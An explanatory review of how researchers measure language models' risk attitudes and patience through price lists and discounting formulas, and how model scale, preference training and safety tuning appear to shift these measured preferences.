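# How scale, preference training and reasoning training change language models' measured patience and attitude to risk

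## How are a language model's patience and attitude to risk measured?

Attitude to risk is how a person or model trades a certain payoff against an uncertain one, and patience is how they trade a payoff now against a larger one later. Economists and psychologists have long measured both in people, mostly by giving them lists of small choices. Researchers now give the same lists to large language models, the text-trained programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

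As Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models increasingly make real trade-offs over resources on other people's behalf. Measuring a model's patience and attitude to risk is useful partly because people who delegate such decisions want to know how it will behave when the outcome is uncertain or far off. Researchers infer both traits from the model's choices alone, without asking it to describe them. In *LLM economicus?*, for example, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) ran classic behavioural economics experiments as text prompts and compared the results with those from humans.

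### Risk: one gamble and eleven sure amounts

A gamble might pay 20 tokens (points in a game, with no use outside it) with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, so it prefers the gamble to any sure amount below 10 tokens and any sure amount above 10 tokens to the gamble.

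Many people would accept less than 10 tokens for certain in place of a 50% chance of 20. The standard explanation is expected utility: the chooser averages the values it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and those values need not be proportional to the amounts. Suppose a chooser values an amount at its square root. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, which is also the value of a sure 5 tokens (√5). Those 5 tokens are the gamble's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, here 10 − 5 = 5 tokens. A positive premium means the chooser is risk averse, zero means it is risk neutral, and a negative premium means it seeks risk. Expected utility theory does not treat risk aversion as a mistake, though a study that marks the option with the higher expected value as correct can make it look like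 one.

Researchers can't observe a model's certainty equivalent directly, so they look for the point where its choices switch. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues used the gamble above in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). They told the model that it was playing a choice game and had to pick either the gamble or a fixed number of tokens. The fixed number ranged from 5 to 15, giving eleven questions, a design economists call a multiple price list. They asked each question 50 times because a model's choice on the same prompt can vary at random.

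The result is eleven fractions: how often the model took the sure 5, the sure 6 and so on. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to these fractions:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

Here x is the sure amount, β₁ sets how steeply the curve climbs and β₀ shifts it sideways. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the model takes each option half the time. That happens where the exponent is zero, so x = −β₀/β₁. If β₀ = −15.14 and β₁ = 2, the certainty equivalent is 7.57, and the model would take a sure 7 about 24% of the time and a sure 8 about 70% of the time.

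Mikaelson and colleagues report 7.57 as the average for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The premium is 10 − 7.57 = 2.43 tokens, which means the model would give up about 24% of the expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

When the sure amount is 10, both options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer either but must still pick one. If it always gambles at 9 and always takes the sure amount at 10, the curve rises from zero to one between those amounts and crosses one half at 9.5. Taken literally, that score is a 5% risk premium, but the chooser has shown no risk aversion because it never gave up any expected value. It would have scored 10.5 if it had always gambled on the tie, and 10 if it had chosen at random. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore count a score of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. For several models that score 9.5, they report an uncertainty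 interval of 9.02 to 9.98, which is what a clean switch between 9 and 10 would produce. On a list with steps of one token, a score half a token away from 10 is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't risk-neutral.

Some models' choices don't yield a certainty equivalent. For example, if a model always picks the first option and the experimenters swap the order half the time, it takes the sure amount half the time, whether that amount is 5 or 15. The curve is then flat, so β₁ is close to zero and the ratio −β₀/β₁ is meaningless. Ross and colleagues therefore test models for competence before scoring them, and for gambles they require a consistent switching point. Only two of their nine models passed. When Mikaelson and colleagues pool results across tasks, they discard sets of choices in which the model reverses direction along the list or takes an obviously worse option at either end.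 These filters are sensible, but they may exclude many of the weak models from a comparison with strong ones.

Comparing percentage premiums across gambles of different widths also requires care, because the maximum possible premium varies. No sensible chooser would accept less than 85 dollars in place of a coin flip between 85 and 115 dollars, so the premium cannot exceed 15% of expected value. For a flip between 0 and 20 tokens, it can reach 100%. When they compare gambles of different widths, Mikaelson and colleagues instead report where the switch falls on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), with one half marking risk neutrality.

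Other studies measure the same thing differently. Ross and colleagues fit a curve in which an amount x has the value x^α. An α below 1 indicates risk aversion over gains, and the square-root chooser above has an α of 0.5. Buchanan and Foster use the scores that a language model gives to every possible next word and then turns into probabilities. With only two options, the formula for this conversion is the same logistic curve as before, with the difference between the two scores in the exponent. Economists already use this formula, which they call the random utility model, to infer how much people value goods from how often they choose them. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the scores as measurements of value, which in principle makes the 50 repeats unnecessary.

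Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods can show why someone takes a small sure sum. She might dislike risk or have no use for a large sum, and her choices would look the same in both cases. This ambiguity is less of a problem when a model appears risk-neutral. If the model maximises the number of tokens, and nothing suggests that later tokens are worth more to it than earlier ones, risk neutrality is the natural description.

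### Patience: money now or money later

Researchers can also measure patience with a price list, using a delay instead of a coin flip. Ross and colleagues offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars at a future date, between a month and 50 years away, and various smaller sums immediately. They looked for the smaller sum at which the models' choices switched, which corresponds to the certainty equivalent in the risk test.

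To turn such switching points into one number, researchers usually assume a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the delayed amount, D is the delay in days, and V is the amount the chooser would accept now instead. The discount rate is k, and a lower k means more patience. If 100 dollars is due in 180 days and k is 0.0016 per day, the denominator is 1.288 and the delayed money is worth about 78 dollars now. If k is 0.013, the denominator is 3.34 and the same money is worth about 30 dollars now.

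Both rates come from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). It reports 0.0016 for versions of Claude and Gemini and for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and takes 0.013 from the healthy control group of an older study of heroin users. Both were measured with the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. A typical item, quoted in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), offers 80 dollars today or 85 dollars in 157 days. The two options are equal in value at a k of about 0.0004, so a chooser who takes the 80 has a higher k and one who waits has a lower k. The score is the geometric midpoint between the highest break-even rate at which the chooser took the money today and the lowest at which it waited, as described in *Selective impairment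 and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition*, a medical study that used a nine-item version. With so few items, only a limited number of scores are possible. That may be why three quite different models share the figure 0.0016, so their equal scores may not mean that they are equally patient.

The main alternative to the hyperbolic formula is exponential discounting, V = Ae^(−kD), in which value shrinks by the same proportion every day. A value of k from one formula cannot be used in the other. At k = 0.013, the exponential formula makes 100 dollars in 180 days worth about 10 dollars now, while the hyperbolic formula makes it worth about 30. Under the hyperbolic formula, the daily rate of loss is k/(1 + kD), so it falls with delay, from 1.3% at the start to about 0.4% after 180 days.

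A hyperbolic chooser can reverse its preference as payments get closer. Suppose one with k = 0.013 is offered 60 dollars today or 100 dollars in 60 days. The later sum is worth about 56 dollars to it today, so it takes the 60. If both payments are pushed back by 180 days, the smaller is worth about 18 dollars and the larger about 24, so it prefers to wait for the larger, but it will change its mind when the smaller payment comes due. An exponential chooser never does this, because the extra delay shrinks both sums by the same factor. People do reverse their preferences, and *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives this as its main argument for the hyperbola. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, also describe a third form, which adds a one-off penalty, known as present bias, for any delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues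 say it is an open question whether any of these curves suits language models, and a second method in their paper gives very different results from the questionnaire.

Patience also has no fixed benchmark like the one expected value provides for risk. Ross and colleagues note that there is no agreed rational discount rate, because the right rate depends on interest rates and other economic conditions. In textbook finance, the chooser compares the offer with what the money could earn elsewhere. At 5% interest a year, 100 dollars in 180 days is worth nearly 98 dollars today, so a model with a k of 0.0016, which looks patient next to the human figure, still discounts far more steeply than that interest rate implies. The nine-item version of the questionnaire also cannot distinguish a chooser who discounts at 5% a year from one with no time preference. Its lowest break-even k is 0.00016, from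 a choice between 54 dollars today and 55 dollars in 117 days. Discounting at 5% a year gives a k of about 0.00014, so both choosers would wait on every item.

An assumption about how the chooser values money also links the two measurements. Keidel and colleagues note that studies of discounting often assume value rises in a straight line with the amount. If the chooser instead values money at its square root, then at k = 0.0016 it would swap 100 dollars in 180 days for about 60 dollars today rather than 78, and the standard calculation would make it look less patient than it is.

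### How developers train a model, and what a comparison can show

A model passes through several stages of training, any of which could change its measured patience and attitude to risk. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, from an enormous number of examples. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, the model learns from judgements of which answers are better. One common method, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), rewards the model for the kind of answers that people rated highly. DPO (direct preference optimisation) instead trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Reasoning training teaches the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, using worked examples, rewards for answers that a program can check, or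 both.

Developers differ in which training stages they use and in what order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with three lines that start from the same base. The Think line goes through supervised training on long worked examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and some others. The Instruct line goes through the same kinds of stage but learns to answer without written working. The RL-Zero line skips supervised training and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the last part of base training, so even a base model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

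Reasoning training differs from answer-time reasoning, which is the working a model writes out before an answer. A prompt can ask for this working even from a model that never had reasoning training. Switching the working on and off in a single model shows how it affects the answer, but doesn't directly show the effect of reasoning training.

Some studies of how preferences change compare small and large models from the same family. If the models also share a generation and a training recipe, size is the main difference between them, and the comparison comes fairly close to showing the effect of scale. It is less informative if the developer trained the small model on different data or with different methods, and developers may not publish those details. Other studies compare an old generation with a new one. This is the easiest comparison to run and the hardest to interpret, because size,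 data and every stage of training usually change together. It can show that newer models behave differently, but not why. Mikaelson and colleagues say their own results could come from scale or from later training.

Checkpoints are the best tool for finding a cause. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. If a developer releases checkpoints from before and after preference training, any difference between them arose during that stage. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints of Olmo 3 for this sort of study. However, the stage combines a method with data, and its effect may depend on earlier training. To isolate one ingredient, researchers have to train the model twice, with and without it. Laubrock (2026) used both approaches in *Represented but misread* to study a different question, whether models can tell human from machine writing. He followed models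 through their checkpoints, then added 2,000 labelled examples to otherwise identical training data to measure the effect of those examples alone. For risk and patience, a result from checkpoints or a controlled training run is stronger evidence of a cause than any number of comparisons between old and new models.

### Coherent preferences or a learned rule

Suppose a model's certainty equivalent rises from 7.57 to 9.5 after a change in size or training. The model may have developed coherent preferences, meaning that its choices are consistent enough for a single utility function to describe them across many questions. Or it may have learned a rule, such as "take the higher expected value", that it applies when a question looks like a textbook exercise.

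The token gamble cannot distinguish between these readings, because a chooser with a linear utility function also takes the higher expected value every time. Consistent answers across rewordings cannot distinguish between them either. Mikaelson and colleagues observe that a calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so a model that merely calculates will look very stable. More informative tests change something that should matter, such as the size of the stakes, who receives the payoff or what the payoff consists of. A chooser with preferences over outcomes has reason to respond to some of these changes, while a model that only applies a rule about numbers has no reason to respond to any of them. Such a model may also fail when the format makes the calculation hard.

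A model might answer questions about patience by applying an interest rate or by reproducing what people typically do. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model, asked how it arrived at its answers, wrote that it had recognised a classic experiment on discount rates and estimated a plausible switching point from the hyperbolic pattern common in people. Such accounts are weak evidence of how a model produced an answer, but the standard experiments and their usual results are plainly in the training text, and a human-looking discount rate could come from there.

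## Do larger and newer models choose closer to expected value?

On plain gambles over tokens or points, newer models choose much closer to expected value than older ones did. The effect of size is less clear, because large models usually differ from smaller models in the same family in more than size. One study of twelve models from 2022 to 2024 seems to contradict the trend, because the newer and larger ones answered questions about preferences more like people do, which usually means further from the textbook answer. The conflict is smaller than it looks, mainly because expected value doesn't determine the answer to most of the questions that produced the human-like answers.

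### Fifteen OpenAI models and one gamble

The longest series of models comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who gave their token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models. These span five generations (GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6) and three sizes (full, mini and nano), which are product tiers, not parameter counts. The researchers used three answer formats and varied which option came first, whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, and whether they asked for an explanation before the answer or only the answer. They kept the models' built-in reasoning modes off throughout.

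The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A score of about 9.5 is risk-neutral on this list, so GPT-4.1 was 1.93 tokens short, GPT-5.1 was 0.21 short, and GPT-5.6 had no measurable gap. About nine-tenths of the change came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, but these averages don't show what caused it.

The smaller models changed less steadily. The average was 7.23 for GPT-4 mini and 10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini, which Mikaelson and colleagues describe as risk seeking. That description is probably too strong. A risk-neutral chooser that picks at random on the tie scores 10, so 10.02 is compatible with choosing by expected value, though errors in both directions could also cancel out in an average over many formats. The nano models first moved away from neutrality, from 8.97 for GPT-4 nano to 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano.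 A score of 7.06 is a risk premium of 29% of expected value, which is larger than the premium for the full-size GPT-4.1 two generations earlier. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

These figures show a trend across generations but no steady effect of size. Among the GPT-4.1 models, the mini model was much closer to risk neutrality than the full-size one. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the nano model was about 2.4 tokens below neutrality.

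Size is more clearly linked to how steady the answers are. Mikaelson and colleagues measured this in two ways. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when they repeat the same prompt. Perturbation stability is the largest difference between certainty equivalents when they change one feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options. Despite the names, a higher figure on either measure means a less stable model. Both figures fell from one generation to the next, with a few exceptions among the mini and nano models. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones within each generation.

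The naming is confusing enough to have caused a mistake in the paper itself. In a second test, of four frontier models, the text calls Claude Opus 5 substantially more stable than the others, but the table shows it was the least stable. Its sampling figure was 0.312 tokens, and none of the other three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6) exceeded 0.034. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens, and swapping the order of the options changed it by 0.95. Neither change affected the other three.

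Opus 5 is also more risk averse than its rivals in many settings, and Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that scaling does not inevitably make models risk neutral. That seems right, since a recent frontier model can remain risk averse. But scale could still push models towards neutrality while Anthropic's later training pushes Opus the other way.

A different dataset suggests that a new model need not be large to follow expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took a gamble that was better or worse on average than a sure alternative. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, took 83% of the better gambles but also 54% of the worse ones. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in a later generation, took 99.9% and 0.2%. The larger GPT-5.2 did no better, taking 99.2% and 2.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a recent model, followed expected value less closely, taking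 84% of the better gambles and 11% of the worse ones.

GPT-5 nano's near-perfect record is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4 nano's 7.06 tokens. The two are different models and faced different gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues also switched off built-in reasoning, which may matter more for a small model than for a large one. Whatever the reason, a model's size and generation don't determine its attitude to risk unless the way of asking is also held constant.

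### Twelve older models and the classic puzzles

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used three models from each of four families: a large recent model, a smaller recent model and an older model. In the Claude family, these were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. The recent models were recent when the project began, so the newest date from 2024.

Each model answered sixteen questions from the psychology literature, 100 times each. Ten test beliefs. For example, one asks whether a large or a small hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The small one does, because percentages vary more in small samples. The other six questions test preferences. Four of these involve risk or unknown odds, one involves a shopping trip, and one involves patience.

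The researchers classified every answer as rational, human-like or "other". On a preference question, a rational answer fits expected utility theory, and a human-like answer departs from the theory in the way most people do. Any other answer counts as "other".

The best-known of the preference questions comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one scenario, the chooser has just received $1,000 and can either add a sure $500 or take a 50% chance of adding $1,000. In the other, the chooser has received $2,000 and must either lose a sure $500 or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios the sure option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about final amounts has no reason to choose differently between them. Yet most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini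 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never did.

Newer and larger models gave human-like answers to more of the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, however, newer and larger models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mainly rational answers to two of the ten questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

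Bini and colleagues estimated the average size of these differences using regressions that account for model family. The table gives the estimated change in the share of answers, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger instead of smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

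The standard error on the 22-point figure is 13 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. They do support the claim that larger models gave fewer rational answers to the preference questions. If the estimates are taken at face value, about a third of the drop in rational answers was matched by a rise in "other" answers rather than human-like ones.

Even the significant results on preferences rest on less evidence than thousands of independent answers would provide. The large models mostly gave the same answer nearly every time, so asking a question 100 times adds little to asking it once. The real sample is closer to six questions and eight models per comparison. Bini and colleagues allow for this by grouping their standard errors by question, but with only six groups, these errors tend to be too small.

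The size comparison is also weak because the paired models differ in more than size. For OpenAI, Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o came out a year later, has no published parameter count and scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate a larger model, a method called distillation, so it may have learned some of its answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Llama 3 8B and 70B have similar architectures and training data.

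An investment task in the same paper measures more directly how much risk the models take. Bini and colleagues showed six of the models 1,000 charts of past share prices, four times each. They asked how much of 1,000 units of money the model would put into the share for a year, with the rest going into a safe bank account. They were studying what drives the decision, and found that larger models' investments depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, as people's do, although one of the two measures of this was not significant for GPT-4.

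The regressions also imply an average investment for each model, which does not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-4 put about 50% of the money into the share and GPT-4o about 59%. Claude 3 Opus put in about 32% and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku about 48%. In the Gemini family, the larger model took more risk, investing about 67% compared with 60% for the smaller one.

### How "more neutral" fits with "more human-like"

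A chooser can be neither risk neutral nor human-like, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. The chooser who values money at its square root is an example. In the puzzle about gains and losses, this chooser values a final 1,500 dollars at √1,500, or about 38.7, and the gamble at 0.5 × √1,000 + 0.5 × √2,000, or about 38.2. It therefore takes the sure option in both scenarios, and Bini and colleagues would classify it as rational. Its certainty equivalent for the token gamble is 5, which indicates far more risk aversion than any average reported for the OpenAI panel.

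A risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer either option in the puzzle, because both leave 1,500 dollars on average. If it gambled both times, its answer would count as "other". So a model that switched from consistent risk aversion to choosing purely by expected value could appear to have become less rational.

Ties like this are common among the preference questions. The next table shows how often each of the four large models gave the human-like answer to the five questions that don't involve time.

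| Question | What expected value favours | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same final amounts, described as gains or as losses | Neither option | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| An even bet to win 110 dollars or lose 100 | Accepting | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining or losing 5,000 dollars, or a sure 5 | Neither option | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
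| A short drive to save 5 dollars on a cheap or an expensive item | No gamble involved | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A bet on an urn with known or unknown proportions of two colours | Neither, if both colours seem equally likely | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the even bet tests whether a model follows expected value, because accepting it earns $5 on average. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted. Claude 3 Opus accepted 34% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12%. The models gave their most uniformly human-like answers to the questions on gains and losses and on the urns, where a risk-neutral chooser could pick any option.

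Models that follow expected value still tend to favor one option when both have the same expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5 nano took only 14% of gambles whose expected value equaled that of the alternative, and GPT-5.2 took 28%. GPT-5.6's score of 9.49 on the token list suggests that it also usually takes a sure 10 over a gamble worth 10 on average. So a model could be almost perfectly risk-neutral when expected values differ and still give the same answer as people do to a puzzle where they are equal.

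The two studies also cover different periods. The largest move towards risk neutrality in the OpenAI panel came after GPT-4.1, which is newer than all twelve models that Bini and colleagues tested, so their results only cover models from before that shift.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, help to fill the gap by testing models from roughly those years on plain sums. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure number of points and a 50:50 gamble, and each was told to maximise its total. The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve as Ross and colleagues, in which α measures risk aversion over gains, and gave a loss of x points the value −λx^α. A λ above 1 indicates loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

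Loss aversion fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which weighted losses about the same as gains or slightly less. Choices also became less noisy with each generation. But α, which measures attitude to risk, did not change significantly (p = 0.074). This agrees well with the token panel, in which GPT-4.1 was still clearly risk averse on a gamble with only gains.

GPT-4.1 also gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4, but gambling more often doesn't necessarily mean choosing closer to expected value. Wang and colleagues' formula includes a pull towards or away from gambling that doesn't depend on the amounts. With a pull of 0.1, for instance, the model gambles at least 10% of the time, however bad the gamble is. For gains, this pull was positive in GPT-4.1 but negative in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so part of the extra gambling was unrelated to the value of the gambles.

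In the comparison with 747 human players, whether GPT-4.1 was more human-like than the older models depended on the measure. It gambled about as often as people did, and the older models did not. But it was less averse to losses than people and much more consistent, which made it less human-like than the older models on those two measures.

The belief questions may suggest a simpler way to connect the findings. A gamble over tokens, like the hospital question, has an answer that a model can calculate if it treats the question as arithmetic, and newer models improved on both. Arithmetic mostly can't settle the puzzles about preferences, so other influences, such as human habits in the training text, can affect the answers more. The answer format may have added to this effect. Bini and colleagues used a template that made the model fill in its choice before writing any explanation. Mikaelson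 and colleagues found that their earlier models were more risk averse when they had to answer without explaining first.

Better arithmetic can't fully explain why newer models choose closer to expected value, though. When Mikaelson and colleagues compared old and new models on realistic scenarios, most of the older models also worked out the expected value, but they then chose against it more often than the newer ones did.

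Changing the puzzle about gains and losses so that the sure option left 1,450 dollars instead of 1,500 would test this account, because the gamble would then be 50 dollars better on average in both scenarios. A model that followed expected value would gamble both times. A sufficiently risk-averse model would take the sure option both times, and one with the human habit would take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. If GPT-5.6 gambled both times and GPT-4 gave the human answer, the apparent conflict would come mostly from comparing older and newer models and from using options with equal expected value. If GPT-5.6 still gave the human answer, its risk neutrality on token gambles would seem to apply to a much narrower range of choices.

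### What a test of size alone would need

The closest thing to a comparison of size alone comes from Buchanan and Foster, who included a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen3. They asked models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out any working. Buchanan and Foster assumed that each model valued an investment as

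V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. A β of zero is risk neutrality.

The larger model was less risk averse in one of three pairs, equally risk averse in another and more risk averse in the third. For Llama 3.1, β was 0.009 at 8 billion parameters and 0.005 at 70 billion. If the standard deviation of an investment with a 5% expected return rose from 10% to 20%, the smaller model would need an expected return of about 8.1% to find it equally attractive, and the larger would need about 6.6%. A risk-neutral chooser would need no increase. Qwen3 had a β of 0.003 at both 8 and 14 billion parameters, while GPT-4o, at 0.007, was more risk averse than GPT-4o mini, at 0.004.

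As in the OpenAI panel, size had a more regular effect on how firmly models chose. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly a difference in V changes the scores a model gives the two letters. This effect was about four times as large in the larger Llama model as in the smaller one, and twice as large in the larger Qwen model. The larger model in each of these open families therefore chose more firmly, even where its attitude to risk was the same as the smaller model's. GPT-4o was again the exception, with a slightly smaller effect than its mini version.

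Research on cognitive biases in general gives no clearer answer about size. In *MindScope* (2024), most biases were weaker in Llama 2 70B than in Llama 2 7B. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), bias fell with size up to a point and then levelled off. However, among the twenty models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the larger OpenAI models seemed somewhat more biased, and the Llama models showed no clear pattern. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), wording and irrelevant numbers affected Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o more than Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

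Part of this disagreement may come from combining different kinds of question into one score. Bini and colleagues found that larger models improve on questions about beliefs but become less rational on questions about preferences. If that pattern holds, a total score can rise or fall with size depending on the test's mix of questions.

A proper test would compare models of several sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order and then given identical later training. Two sizes are too few, because a difference between two models could be an accident of training. Researchers should also train each size more than once. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a controlled experiment to separate the effects of pretraining (the stage that produces a base model), later training data and chance variation between training runs. Pretraining was the main source of cognitive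 biases, but chance also had a small effect. A difference of half a token between two sizes would mean little if two runs at the same size differed by as much.

Researchers should include many gambles in which one option is clearly better on average, and report decisiveness separately from risk aversion. They should also report how many small models fail to produce a usable switching point.

Running the same questions on the base models would help most in separating the effects of size from those of preference training. Bini and colleagues suspect that large recent models give human-like answers partly because developers rely more on RLHF to train them, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the differences between finished assistants that seem to come from size actually come from preference training. Base models often don't follow instructions, which makes a price list hard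 to use, but researchers could use Buchanan and Foster's method because it needs only the model's scores for the two possible answers.

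## Does preference training make models more risk averse?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless, helpful and honest answers can make it more cautious with money, at least in the main experiment on the question. But that experiment used a small amount of supervised tuning, not the preference training that laboratories use. There is little evidence on preference training itself, and the results are mixed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) used Olmo 3's checkpoints and found no systematic change in attitude to risk from the preference-training stage (DPO).

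### Fifty models and five tasks

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the attitude to risk of 50 models, then fine-tuned five models and measured again. Each model did five tasks, 100 times each:

- It called itself risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving.
- It rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- It received 10 dollars and could stake any part of it on a bet, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake.
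- It picked one of six coin flips. Option A paid 28 dollars either way and option F paid 2 or 70 dollars. The expected value rose from 28 dollars for A to 36 for E and F.
- It divided money between a share index fund, which returned 9.08% a year on average with a standard deviation of 17.93%, and a safer government bond, which returned 4.25%. It answered on a scale from 0 (nothing in the fund) to 10 (everything).

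A risk-neutral chooser would bet all 10 dollars, because each dollar bet earns 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 × 1 = 0.155 dollars on average. It would also pick option E or F and put everything in the fund. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the amount of money would bet only about 1.29 dollars and pick option D.

Most models' stakes fell between those of the two choosers. GPT-4o averaged $3.39, GPT-4 $4.09 and Claude 3 Opus $4.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked $9.56, and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, staked nothing.

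But the wording of the bet is ambiguous. If the winnings of two and a half times the stake include the stake, each dollar staked loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser should stake nothing. A low stake could therefore result from this reading of the question rather than from risk aversion.

The models' descriptions of themselves did not always match their choices. GPT-4 Turbo described itself as risk neutral all 100 times but staked only 4.87 dollars on average. Baichuan2-7B-Chat described itself as risk averse every time and rated its willingness to take risks at zero, yet it staked 5.90 dollars. Across all 50 models, however, Ouyang and colleagues find that the labels and the choices tend to agree.

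They also found that more risk-averse models tended to rank higher on a public safety leaderboard. The relationship was weak, with one ranking accounting for about 9% of the variation in the other. Still, it gave them a reason to test whether safety training makes models more cautious.

### Tuning on harmless, helpful and honest answers

Ouyang and colleagues used 178 questions with good and bad answers: 58 about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. They tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on this set, then repeated the risk tasks.

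They give the most detail on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which initially had the fewest ethical constraints. It answered about half of the ethical test questions correctly before tuning, and between 95% and 100% after tuning on all three qualities. They also tuned separate versions on only one quality each. The table gives the average answers.

| Task | Risk-neutral answer | Untuned | Harmless only | Helpful only | Honest only | All three |
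|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness, 0 to 10 | – | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Dollars staked, out of 10 | 10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Coin flip chosen, A = 1 to F = 6 | 5 or 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Amount in the fund, 0 to 10 | 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The version tuned on all three qualities was more cautious on every task. The results for the versions tuned on a single quality are harder to interpret. Tuning on helpfulness alone made the model stake less and choose a much safer coin flip, but it also made the model put more in the fund and rate itself as more willing to take risks. A general increase in risk aversion should have made it more cautious on all four measures.

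All four tuned versions described themselves as risk averse in every answer. The size of that change is unclear because the paper contains two incompatible profiles of the untuned model. In one table, it mostly describes itself as risk neutral and almost never as risk loving, while in another it describes itself as risk loving 54 times out of 100 and never as risk neutral.

The amount available to bet also matters. When the model tuned on all three qualities had 100 or 1,000 dollars instead of 10, it staked nothing in any of its 100 answers. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this well. Under expected utility theory with a smooth utility curve, a chooser should stake at least a little on any bet with a positive average return, such as this one, because risk aversion has almost no effect when only a few cents are at stake. The square-root chooser would stake about 13 dollars out of 100.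 Either the model misread the bet as a losing one, or something other than a curved utility function led it to stake nothing.

Ouyang and colleagues then instructed the models to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse. The untuned Mistral staked $8.76 when told to be risk loving and $1.78 when told to be risk averse. The version tuned on all three qualities staked nothing under any instruction and always chose option B. The researchers conclude that the tuning creates a lasting caution that prompts can't easily override.

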